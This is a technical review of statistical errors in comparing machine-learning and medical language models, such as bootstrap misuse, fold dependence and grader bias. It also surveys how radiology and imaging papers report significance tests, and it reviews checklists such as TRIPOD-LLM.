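*Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2016) explains why tests on bootstrap samples go wrong. Two models may be equally good over all questions of a kind, but on any 500 of them one model will nearly always be slightly ahead by luck. A bootstrap draws only from those 500, where the lead is a real difference, so a test on the redrawn questions will tend to detect it.

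Janitza and colleagues prove that, for a simple test of an average, using a single bootstrap sample as if it were the original data doubles the variance of the test statistic. Half of the variance comes from drawing the original sample and half from resampling it. A test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% then has an actual rate of 17%, and one with an intended rate of 1% has an actual rate of 7%. In a 2014 version of the paper, they checked the proof with 500,000 simulated datasets and found a variance of 2.00 instead of 1.00.

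A t-test across many replicates is worse, because it also shrinks the standard error. With *R* replicates, the variance of *t* for two equally good models is about

$$\mathrm{Var}(t) \approx R + 1$$

where a sound test would have a variance of about 1. The false-positive rates in the table follow from this formula.

| Replicates in the t-test | *t* in the example | False positives if the models are equally good |
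|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 | 71% |
| 100 | 17 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 95% |

With 1,000 replicates, even a lead of one question in 500 would give a *t* of about 3.7 and count as highly significant.

Janitza and colleagues also tried single bootstrap samples on real health data. They took 1,914 participants in a US health survey and tested whether each of 28 characteristics, such as age or smoking history, was linked to a blood marker of inflammation. They ran these tests on 1,000 copies of the data, each with the marker values shuffled among the participants to remove any true link. An average of 1.36 links per copy were significant, close to the 1.4 expected by chance, but the average rose to 6.12 when they tested bootstrap samples of the shuffled data. When they instead drew about 63% of the participants without replacement, the average was 1.40. A single subsample of this kind therefore gives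 a valid test, although a t-test across 30 overlapping subsamples would again count the same people many times.

None of this applies to a proper bootstrap test, which uses the spread of the replicates as the uncertainty of the gap, without dividing it by the square root of the number of replicates.

### Resampling runs and resampling questions

A similar mistake can arise when a team runs each model several times. The blogger cstorm125, a developer of the Thai language model WangchanBERTa, simulated it in May 2026. The satirical post *Abuse-Bootstrapping-for-Narrower-Confidence-Intervals no Jutsu* (cstorm125, 2026) describes teams that retrain an open model for a language or a field such as medicine, gain half a point or a point on their own test, and need the gain to look reliable.

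The simulated test has 4,000 questions. Base model A always answers 42% of them correctly and always gets 28% wrong. On each of the remaining 30%, its chance of being right is between 20% and 80%, so its score varies slightly between runs around an average of 57%. Model B, an exact copy of A, represents a failed retraining. Model C represents a successful one and always gets right 40 questions that A always gets wrong, which makes it 1 percentage point better. Each model takes the test eight times. cstorm125 repeated this on 2,000 simulated tests and compared six methods.

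| Method | False positives (A against B) | Power (A against C) | Typical 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test on one run | 4.9% | 38.5% | ±1.17 points |
| Paired t-test on each question's eight-run average | 4.8% | 99.5% | ±0.50 |
| 30 genuinely new runs, tested across runs | 6.1% | 100% | ±0.20 |
| Question bootstrap, unpaired | 0.0% | 0.3% | ±1.88 |
| Run bootstrap | 0.0% | 42.6% | ±1.05 |
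| Run bootstrap, divided by √30 | 40.2% | 100% | ±0.19 |

McNemar's test on one run is valid but has low power. It detected the gain in two of five trial comparisons of A and C, and both times the observed lead was about 2 points, double the true one. The paired t-test uses each question's average score over all eight runs, so each question counts once. Averaging removes most of the randomness in the answers, and the test detects the 1-point gain almost every time.

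The run bootstrap resamples the answers but not the questions. It picks one of the eight recorded answers to each question at random, adds up the test score, and repeats the process 30 times. The 30 simulated runs vary about as much as real single runs do. In the last row of the table, the evaluator divides their standard deviation by √30, as if the models had taken the test 30 more times. This gives a claimed standard error of about 0.10 points for the gap. But the estimate still relies on eight real runs, and its true standard error, counting only the randomness in the answers, is about 0.23 points. A gap of 0.2 points therefore counts as significant, although chance alone produces one at least that large in 40% of comparisons. With 1,000 replicates instead of 30, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 87%.

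Leaving out the division makes the run bootstrap's interval too wide, because it then describes how far two single runs might differ, while the estimate is an average over eight runs. In the simulation, this version of the bootstrap produced no false positives but missed more than half of the real gains.

The unpaired question bootstrap detected the better model's 1-point gain in only 0.3% of the simulated tests. It draws one set of 4,000 questions for model A and a separate set for model C, so one model may happen to get more of the easy questions. This variation widens the interval to 1.88 points on either side of the observed gap, so a 1-point gain is rarely significant. A paired bootstrap avoids the problem and gives almost the same result as the paired t-test. A developer who used the unpaired version might abandon a training method that works, and a buyer might conclude that two products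 are equally good when one is better.

Wang shows the same loss with real models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Two versions of a model started from the same point, and one stayed ahead throughout the rest of training. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. A paired bootstrap put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, which rose to 3.5 after averaging the results of five successive checkpoints (saved versions).

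### What repeated runs can and cannot establish

Resampling runs estimates how much a model's score would change if it took the same test again, while resampling questions estimates how much it would change on another test of the same kind. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, where one model gets 50 right and the other 52. If both models always give the same answers, every run will show the same 2-point gap, and resampling runs will put the gap's uncertainty at zero. But a model with a 50% chance of being right on a randomly chosen question has a standard deviation of 5 points on a test of that length, so a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

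Analyzing runs alone is enough when the goal is to answer a specific set of questions, which is not the case for a medical exam. Wang's examples of such a goal are passing a driving test with published questions and solving particular open problems.

The cstorm125 simulation makes run-based methods look better than they would usually be. Its failed model is an exact copy of the base model, so neither is better on any question, and the choice of questions adds no uncertainty to the gap. Real retraining tends to help on some questions and harm on others. Suppose it turned 1% of questions from always wrong to always right and another 1% the other way, with no net gain across the pool. The choice of 4,000 questions would then add a standard error of 0.22 points, which would not show up in repeated runs on the same questions. For a claim about questions of this kind in general, the false-positive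 rate with 30 genuinely new runs would rise from about 5% to about 40%. The paired t-test on question averages would stay near 5%, because it measures the variation between questions.

The effect of ignoring the error from the choice of questions depends on the models. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that for two closely related models this standard error was only about a sixth of the standard error from randomness in the answers, so ignoring it would make little difference when comparing a few runs. But averaging over more runs reduces only the error from randomness. The two errors are about equal at 36 runs, and beyond that the ignored error is larger.

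All these rates are for a single comparison between two models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs, and tested every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons. At least one pair was significant in about 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would give 26%.

Bootstrap intervals are also a problem for small test sets, even when the evaluator resamples the right unit. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and, like Bowyer and colleagues, warned against using bootstrap intervals for them.

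### Paired tests on a grader's scores

In benchmarks such as HealthBench, a language model grades the replies. A valid paired test on the grades can show that this grader scores one model higher, but doctors might not, since such graders often favour longer or more confident replies.

Suppose two models are equally good, but model A writes longer replies and the grader adds 2 points to longer replies. If the differences between paired replies have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error over 5,000 conversations is 0.42 points, and A's 2-point lead is almost five standard errors. Testing on more conversations would make this false result more significant.

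Arawjo's simulations give little support to a common defence of such tests, that the grader agrees well with human raters. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a small constant bias is easier to detect when the grades contain little random error. In one demonstration, imaginary researchers combine several graders, check them on separate data and have two people rate a random subset of the items. They find "substantial" agreement and a highly significant result, but the result is false.

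Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the replies, and the evaluator uses their grades to estimate how far off the automatic grades are. The test then accounts for both the correction and its uncertainty. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-graded items for this. The method removes bias only relative to the human raters, so their disagreements, which are often large in medicine, still affect the result.

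### Comparing a training method with itself

Even a correct paired test on unbiased scores can lead to a false conclusion if the claim is about how the model was made. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, using published methods for finding prostate cancer in MRI scans, finding pancreatic cancer in CT scans and judging whether lung nodules are malignant. They trained the first two methods seven times each and the third ten times, keeping each method's data the same and varying only the random elements of training, such as the starting values and the order of the scans. Each trained system was an ensemble of 5 or 20 models whose outputs are combined, which should already even out some of the chance variation.

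The systems were scored on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a system ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. The best and worst runs differed by 3.8 points for pancreatic cancer, 2.3 for prostate cancer and 1.7 for lung nodules.

Bosma and colleagues then compared the runs of each method with one another by paired bootstrap on the test patients. Because the compared runs came from the same method, about 5% of the comparisons should have been significant. Instead, 26 of 174 (15%) were significant, three of them with p-values below 0.001. Among comparisons of single models, 3,534 of 22,180 (16%) were significant.

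Bosma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.6 to 20.2% for the percentage, but this interval is too narrow because it treats the 174 comparisons as independent trials. The comparisons come from only 24 trained systems and include each pair of runs in both directions.

Language researchers had found the same effect earlier, with far more training runs. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained 100,000 small neural networks for each of seven tasks, such as finding names in news text, and compared identical methods with each other. Between 10.7% and 34.5% of the comparisons were significant, depending on the task. They also tried keeping only the best of 50 versions on each side, judged on separate practice data, as developers often do. Between 9.4% and 29.1% of the comparisons were still significant, because the practice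 score predicted the test score poorly.

Reimers and Gurevych argue that a test may correctly show that one trained model is better than another, but that it is a mistake to conclude that the method behind it is better. A larger test set does not prevent this mistake. Suppose retraining shifts a model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, and two runs of the same method disagree on 15% of questions. A paired test will find a significant difference between the runs in about 13% of cases with 500 questions and in about 60% with 10,000. The rate rises because the larger test set measures each model more precisely, and the models really are different.

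The distinction hardly matters to a hospital, which will use only the model it buys. But a team that trained a single model with a new medical corpus or recipe can claim only that this model beats its base model, not that the corpus or recipe is better.

For claims about a recipe, Bosma and colleagues recommend a permutation test that shuffles the scores of several training runs between the two methods. They checked the test on 30,000 simulated comparisons with ten runs per method, and 4.7% were significant. They used randomly generated predictions in place of real runs because retraining models that often would have been impractical.

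Like all run-based methods, a permutation test on runs supports conclusions only about the test set at hand. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of repeated trainings of Google's early language model BERT, introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples training runs and test examples together. Its interval therefore accounts for the variation expected from both new training runs and new test questions.

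The obstacle to repeated training is the computing time it takes. Each ensemble for prostate or pancreatic cancer took about 180 hours on a graphics processor, and Bosma and colleagues estimate that a sound comparison needs five to ten training runs. They ask whether the added rigour justifies the environmental impact. Repeating the training of a large language model can take far more computing. For teams that cannot do this, *Statistical significance testing* advises that an ordinary test on the test items may be the best option left. That is reasonable as long as the paper limits its claim to the model it tested.

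The 15% and 34.5% figures do not carry over directly to medical language models. They come from much smaller networks, while medical adaptation starts from a model that has already had most of its training, so its results may vary less. The variation also differed between Bosma's tasks, and the best and worst runs at outlining the pancreas on a scan were only 0.2 points apart. A team can measure the variation in its own method by retraining a few times.

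The same uncertainty affects competitions, because they rank each team by a single trained system. Bosma and colleagues applied the variation in their prostate program to the entries in PI-CAI, a prostate cancer detection contest. If every team retrained its system, the winner would have a 38% chance of coming first again.

### Dependence between cross-validation folds

Researchers with few patients often use cross-validation instead of a fixed test set. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. This gives ten scores for each method, and researchers may be tempted to run a paired t-test on the ten differences between two methods' scores.

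The ten differences are not independent. Any two training sets share most of their patients, and each test fold is part of the training data for all the others. The differences therefore tend to be too high or too low together, so their spread understates the real uncertainty. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions makes this worse because it adds more scores from the same patients.

A common correction adds a term for the overlap to the standard error. If *J* is the number of differences, *D̄* their average and *S* their standard deviation, the corrected statistic is

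$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{S\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 differences, an average lead of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 4 points. The ordinary paired t-test gives a *t* of 4.42 and a p-value of 0.000055. With ten folds, the test set is a ninth the size of the training set, and the corrected test, which uses this ratio, gives a *t* of 1.73 and a p-value of 0.091. More repetitions reduce only the 1/*J* term in the corrected standard error, where *J* is the number of differences, so the standard error does not approach zero.

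Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often tests gave false positives in 420 simulated settings. They took data from four fields, including brain imaging and handwritten digits, and made two copies of each sample. They scrambled the same share of the correct answers in each copy, but chose the cases separately. Programs trained on the two copies should therefore perform equally well on average. With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference about 19% of the time. The rate was 77% with 30 rounds and approached 100% as the number of rounds increased.

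They also combined this error with the one at the start of this section by drawing 1,000 bootstrap values from the fold differences and running a t-test on them. The false-positive rate was again high. Checking instead how many of the same bootstrap values fell on each side of zero kept false positives under control but had very little power.

The standard correction assumes a fixed amount of dependence, and its false-positive rate was clearly too high in 44% of the ten-fold settings in one set of simulations. Zeng and colleagues propose a test, SHARP, that repeatedly splits the data into two halves and cross-validates within each. The halves share no patients, so the difference between their results shows how large the chance variation is. SHARP controlled false positives reliably, but it trains every model on half the data, which can change the ranking if one method needs more data than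 the other. For small samples, Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative.

Zeng and colleagues also looked at how often published studies make the mistake. Of 210 studies in high-impact journals that tested differences between folds, 204 (97%) used a test that ignores the dependence. Out of 1,875 studies that compared models, only these 210 described their methods clearly enough to judge, so the 97% does not describe biomedical machine learning as a whole. The share was no lower in journals with stricter policies or among studies that published their code. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge having made the mistake in their own earlier work.

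It applies even less to medical language models. Tests such as MedQA have a fixed set of questions, and a model that answers them once produces no folds. The problem arises mainly when a team trains a language model to classify a few hundred patient records and cross-validates the result. There is a false-positive rate for the misuse of replicates and runs, but no count of the papers that make these mistakes. cstorm125 names no paper that divides by the square root of the number of replicates. Simulations can show how often a method fails when two models are equally good, but not how many medical language-model papers use it, or in how many of those papers the models are equally good. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction about the 204 studies and call for reassessing the findings rather than dismissing them. A large difference may well remain significant under a correct test.

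## Surveys of what published papers report

Surveys of published papers show how often researchers test their comparisons for statistical significance and how often they leave out the details needed to judge them. The surveys cover medical journals, where most authors are doctors testing chatbots built by others, and technical conferences, where most are developers presenting their own programs and have more reason to claim superiority.

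### Missing details in radiology studies

Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology studies of language models, published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. They searched two medical databases and left out technical archives. Three reviewers coded each study independently, using items from two reporting checklists, and settled disagreements by consensus. In a trial on 29 articles, the reviewers agreed 97% of the time.

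Every study named its model, but only 68 (27.6%) gave the exact version and 88 (35.8%) the date of use. Full prompts appeared in 101 studies (41.1%), while 64 printed no prompts at all. Only 56 (22.8%) stated how many times they asked the model each question, and 41 (16.7%) mentioned settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

The model version and the wording of the prompt can change the result of a comparison. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's chatbot might have been running any of three versions of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024, without showing the user which one. It also cites a radiology study in which the model's answers changed substantially when the prompt said "determine" instead of "calculate" before the name of a scale for grading liver lesions.

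The number of attempts at each question can affect a model's score, depending on how researchers combine the answers. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. If it gets three attempts and needs only one right answer, its expected score is 97%, while an equally good model with one attempt has an expected score of 70%. Of the 51 radiology studies that repeated their questions, 42 explained how they combined the answers and 28 checked how consistent the answers were.

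Suh and colleagues' percentages are weak evidence about developers' own papers, because only two of the 246 studies tested a model that their authors had built. Another limit is that 130 studies tested a single model, so they could not rank models. GPT-4 was by far the most common model, tested in 153 studies. Only 47 studies compared a model with human readers, and 20 of those mentioned whether the readers were blinded.

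### Comparisons among three or more readers

Of the 82 radiology studies that compared at least three "readers", counting both models and people, 15 (18.3%) corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons and 11 (13.4%) used a statistical method suited to several groups.

Six of the eleven used Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to three or more models. Write *k* for the number of models, *G* for the number of questions each model got right and *L* for the number of models that got a given question right. The statistic is

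$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left[k\sum_j G_j^2 - \left(\sum_j G_j\right)^2\right]}{k\sum_i L_i - \sum_i L_i^2}$$

and the chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom gives the p-value. Questions that every model got right, or every model got wrong, add nothing to the denominator. For the two models in the worked example, *Q* is 3.0, the same as McNemar's statistic. With more models, a significant *Q* shows only that they are not all equally good. To find out which ones differ, researchers still need paired tests with a correction. The other five studies used regression methods (mixed-effects models or generalized estimating equations) that allow for the correlation between answers to the same case.

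The studies outside the 18.3% were not necessarily in error. A study with three readers may have had nothing to correct because it planned a single comparison or published no p-values. Four studies reported skipping the correction because their work was exploratory. Suh and colleagues do not report how many of the 82 studies ran any significance test, or how many of the tests were paired. Their figures therefore show that corrections are rarely reported, but not how many conclusions would change if corrections were applied.

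Small samples are a clearer problem. The 109 studies that tested models on radiology cases used a median of 134 cases, and half used between 100 and 230. If two models disagree on 15% of cases, a study with 134 cases has 80% power only when the true gap is about 9 points or more. Contamination is also possible, because 71 of the 109 studies took their cases from public sources and none of them rephrased the cases.

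### Claims of superiority at an imaging conference

The most detailed survey of developers' claims covers medical imaging, not language models. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, analysed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 dealt with classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 with segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour. Two researchers coded each paper independently, and two others helped resolve disagreements.

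More than 80% of the papers claimed that their new method outperformed earlier ones and printed the best score in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test. More than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Many of the rest gave the spread across cross-validation folds or training runs, which doesn't show how much a score would change with new patients.

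The median gap between the best and second-best methods was small, at 1 percentage point of accuracy in classification and 0.01 on the Dice coefficient in segmentation. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between the program's outline and the reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

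Tests are more common in leading biomedical journals, though far from universal. Zeng and colleagues surveyed machine learning studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that 1,008 of the 1,875 that compared models (54%) had no clear significance test or confidence interval. The remaining 46% is not strictly comparable with the conference figures of 10 and 13%, because it also counts studies that gave only a confidence interval.

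### Estimating the chance that a claim is false

Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the probability that each winning method was really no better than the runner-up, which they call the probability of a false claim. The estimate cannot exceed 50%, because the winner had the higher score.

For classification, the calculation starts with three published numbers: the accuracy of the winner, *p̂_A*, the accuracy of the runner-up, *p̂_B*, and the number of test images, *n*. A fourth number, *p̂*₁₁, is the share of images that both methods got right. Papers almost never publish it, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume a value. From these they worked out how many images only one of the methods got right:

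$$x_1 = n(\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_{11}), \qquad x_2 = n(\hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_{11})$$

These are the discordant counts that McNemar's test uses. The next step is Bayesian, with a prior that favours neither method. Given the counts, the plausible values of the true shares *p*₁ (only A right) and *p*₂ (only B right) follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one:

$$(p_1, p_2, 1-p_1-p_2) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(x_1+1,\; x_2+1,\; n-x_1-x_2+2)$$

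A computer then draws many pairs of values from this distribution. The proportion of draws in which *p*₁ is no larger than *p*₂ is the probability of a false claim.

In the worked example, both models were right on 77% of the questions. The probability of a false claim is about 4%, half the p-value of 0.08 from the two-sided McNemar's test. A 5% limit on the probability of a false claim is therefore more lenient than the usual two-sided significance threshold.

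Segmentation scores are graded, so the formula resembles a paired t-test:

$$P(\text{false claim}) = T_{n-1}\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\hat{\mu}_B - \hat{\mu}_A)}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 s_A s_B r}}\right)$$

Here *μ̂* is a method's average Dice score, *s* is the standard deviation of its scores, *r* is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and *T* is the cumulative t-distribution. If the lead is 0.01, both standard deviations are 0.18 and the correlation is 0.67, the probability of a false claim is about 30% with 62 images and below 5% with 620.

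Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers published enough information for the calculation. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of these classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. False claims were more likely in classification, despite its larger test sets, because each image yields only a right or wrong answer, whereas a segmentation outline contains information from every pixel.

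The 86% includes papers with only a 6% probability of a false claim, whose claims are 94% likely to be true under the method's assumptions, so it is not the share of claims that are false. The papers above 30% are more worrying. The estimate also leaves out some reasons to doubt the claims. It does not account for developers who try many versions on the same test images and publish the best, or for test data that leak into training, although Christodoulou and colleagues mention both. It also does not include the variation between training runs that Bosma and colleagues measured.

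### The assumed agreement between models

The main weakness of the analysis is its assumed value for the share of images that both compared methods got right. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this share by running five types of image network on 12 medical classification tasks, most of them small. The median was 0.67, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.47 to 0.83. They then applied the median to every paper, regardless of how accurate its methods were.

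Some values are arithmetically impossible. If one model gets 86% right and the other 83%, both must be right on at least 69% of the images and at most 83%. When the assumed value fell outside the possible range, Christodoulou and colleagues replaced it with the nearest possible one. The consequences are large for the worked example:

| Assumed share that both got right | Value after adjustment | Only A right | Only B right | Probability of a false claim |
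|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (lower quartile) | 0.69 | 85 | 70 | 11% |
| 0.67 (median) | 0.69 | 85 | 70 | 11% |
| 0.77 (true value) | 0.77 | 45 | 30 | 4% |
| 0.83 (upper quartile) | 0.83 | 15 | 0 | 0.002% |

In the example, the median assumption nearly triples the true figure and raises it above 5%. It assumes the two models never miss the same question, which is the least favourable case for the winner. The same happens to any pair of methods whose average accuracy is above 83.5%. When the runner-up's accuracy is below 67%, the adjustment has the opposite effect. It assumes the runner-up is never right when the winner is wrong, which makes the winner's lead look almost certain.

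Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles and report that their conclusions held. This supports the general finding that many leads are too small for their test sets, but it gives little reason to trust the figure for a single paper. They nevertheless offer their charts to peer reviewers as a quick way to check individual papers.

They calculate that a classification paper needs a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, for a lead of 1 point to have a false-claim probability below 5%. For a lead of 0.01 in segmentation, ten times the median, or about 620, is enough. Test sets of these sizes make an observed lead credible, but a developer planning a study needs a larger one. If two methods disagree on 15% of the images and the true gap is 1 point, a test with 4,000 images has only about a 37% chance of finding a significant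 difference.

Nobody has coded a comparable set of medical language-model papers in this way, so these percentages do not apply to them. The same calculation can still be done, because an exam answer, like an image classification, is either right or wrong. MedGemma 27B leads GPT-4o by 1.2 points on 1,273 MedQA questions. The false-claim probability for that lead is about 20% under the same assumption as Christodoulou and colleagues, or about 9% if the two models disagree on only 10% of the questions. A medical model and its base model probably agree more often than two unrelated programs do, which would make a given lead between them more credible.

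Language-model developers could also make the assumption unnecessary by publishing their model's answer to every question, which would let anyone count the discordant questions. They can do this because exam questions such as MedQA's are public, unlike many hospital scans.

### Samples and comparators in clinical reviews

Reviews of single medical specialties often criticise samples and comparators, though few define their terms. Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, reviewed 31 studies from 2023 to 2025, with samples ranging from 6 written cases to 4,786 patients. They judged 35% of the samples inadequate, but their methods section sets no threshold for adequacy. Twelve studies (39%) compared models only with each other or with the text of guidelines, not with experts. Twenty-four studies (77%) had no blinding, so assessors could have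 favoured the new technology. Most studies asked each question only once. The review's counts may be unreliable, as it gives the number of cross-sectional studies as 19 in one place and 22 in another.

A study comparing the accuracy of two chatbots can use a good answer key instead of a comparison with experts. But 13 of the 31 studies used other language models as their comparator, and such a study cannot show that the better model is good enough for patients. *Clinical applications of large language models in knee osteoarthritis* (2025) also criticizes several studies for lacking control groups or human benchmarks, but gives no count.

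Reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on similar evidence. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, rated 10 of 14 studies as high quality and none as low. Five of the 14 did not disclose their prompts, nine had no statement about data availability and four did not say which year's exam they had used. The reviewers rated the studies with a 12-item list that they had put together themselves and had not validated. A study needed ten points to be rated "high quality", so it could get that rating without disclosing either its prompts or its data.

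The same review also has a problem with its unit of analysis. Zong and colleagues compared pass rates using Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent observations, but their observations were records of models taking exams. GPT-3.5 contributed 27 records from only eight publications. One model's results on several similar exams, with the same prompts and researchers, are not independent. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence, although Zong and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 is hardly in doubt.

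The choice of which result to quote can matter as much as the choice of test. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, collected 247 studies and converted their results to a scale from 0 to 1. When a study had tested several models, they used the average score. Using the best model's score instead raised the mean accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78. Part of that increase comes from real differences between models, and part comes from luck in which model scored highest. A reader who sees only the best model's score cannot tell how much of it is luck.

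The same review offers some evidence against a link between poor reporting and inflated scores. Matsuoka and colleagues gave each study up to five points for basic transparency, such as reporting the model version and sample size. Excluding studies with fewer than three points changed the average scores by at most 0.004. However, the points don't cover significance tests or the fairness of comparisons, so this result doesn't show whether claims of superiority were justified. The reviewers used GPT-5 mini to sort the results into categories and verified its work with an automated consistency check instead of human raters.

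None of these reviews counts how many clinical language-model studies used a paired test. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), which assessed 39 medical benchmarks, came closest. Two reviewers rated, among other things, whether each benchmark paper used suitable statistics to compare models and gave confidence intervals. They answered "cannot tell" when a paper left out its sampling, validation or testing methods. They found that 10 of the 39 papers (26%) reported too little for a full assessment, but this figure covers all the criteria, not just the statistical ones.

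### Comparators and statistics in the reporting checklists

A reporting checklist lists the details that authors should include in a paper, and many journals ask for a completed copy with each submission. Three checklists now cover medical language models. TRIPOD-LLM is the broadest, with 19 main items and 50 subitems (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, 2025). MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short checklist for studies of accuracy, which Park and colleagues expanded from six categories to eight in 2025. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), 531 people took part in the consensus process for CHART.

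| Checklist | Comparators | Sample size | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | how authors compared the model with other models, humans or standards | numbers of participants and outcomes, for patient data only | statistical uncertainty, among the limitations |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | no category | no category | number of attempts, how authors combined them, and their consistency |
| CHART | no separate heading | how authors determined it | methods of analysis, including reproducibility of replies |

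TRIPOD-LLM is the only one of the three with an item devoted to comparators. Authors can satisfy it by describing the comparison, without explaining why they chose those models or left out stronger ones. They can even copy the baselines' scores from older reports, as long as they disclose it. The sample-size items apply to patient data, so they don't cover a study of exam questions, although another item calls for a quantitative description of any dataset. No item in TRIPOD-LLM requires a significance test or a confidence interval.

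CHART is more explicit about statistics. One item reads "Report how the sample size was determined," as shown in the form that Hubbleday, Patel and Bhargava completed for their study, *Quality of Olfactory Dysfunction Information Across Digital Health Platforms*. An author can satisfy this item by stating that 20 questions were chosen for convenience. A power calculation would be a better answer, but the item does not require one.

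MI-CLEAR-LLM has no category for comparators or significance tests because Park and colleagues designed it to supplement broader guidelines. Its category on the independence of test data is the most useful for judging a claim of superiority. Authors should disclose any overlap with training data and, for questions taken from the internet, give the exact URLs and consider whether the model could have encountered the questions before.

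These gaps are partly deliberate. Gallifant and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is "not a quality appraisal tool". Even when a checklist doesn't change the experiment, it can help readers see a weak comparison by making the report complete. But readers must still judge the comparison themselves, so they need to know what a fair baseline or a paired test looks like. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) have since added a fourth consensus checklist, REFINE, which also covers imaging models.

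### Reporting before and after July 2024

Suh and colleagues tested whether reporting improved after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online on 25 July 2024. They compared 124 radiology studies published before that date with 122 published from then through the end of December.

| Detail reported | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% | 0.71 |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% | < 0.001 |
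| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% | 0.08 |
| Temperature or similar settings | 13.7% | 19.4% | 0.31 |
| Corrected p-values (three or more readers) | 26.3% | 11.4% | 0.08 |
| Method for several groups (three or more readers) | 18.4% | 9.1% | 0.22 |

They made 27 comparisons and applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold to about 0.002. Only the fall in full prompts had a p-value below it. In the text they also call a rise in studies with ethics approval significant, although its p-value of 0.01 is above that threshold.

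A checklist that calls for prompts seems unlikely to have made authors withhold them. Some of the fall reflects a shift to partial disclosure, because the share of studies that printed only examples of their prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. The kinds of study also changed, with more extracting data from radiology reports, and a different mix of tasks or journals could affect how much authors print. Suh and colleagues did not adjust for such changes.

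Five months of follow-up is too short to test a checklist, mainly because papers take so long to appear. Most authors who published in autumn 2024 had probably finished their experiments, and often submitted their manuscripts, before July. They could still have added a prompt during revision, but could hardly have asked every question five times by then. Suh and colleagues acknowledge sorting studies by publication date instead of submission date as a limitation.

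The cut-off date makes the problem worse. TRIPOD-LLM appeared as a preprint in July 2024, but *Nature Medicine* did not publish it until 8 January 2025, after the last study in the survey. MI-CLEAR-LLM came out on 12 September 2024, so the studies from the first seven weeks of the "after" period appeared before that checklist existed.

The comparison could also have missed a real improvement. The share of studies giving the exact model version would have had to rise from 26.6% to about 51% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the corrected threshold. The figures on p-value correction come from only 38 studies before the cut-off and 44 after it. If the share of studies correcting their p-values had doubled from 26% to 52%, the test would have had less than a one in four chance of detecting the change.

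Suh and colleagues reply that reporting was still poor in December 2024, so their findings remain relevant. The findings are relevant to the state of the literature, but not to the effect of the checklists. A better test of that effect would sort studies by submission date, follow them for several years and compare journals that enforce a checklist with similar journals that do not. Without that comparison, even a clear improvement might have other causes, such as authors switching from chatbot websites to programming interfaces that record the model version.

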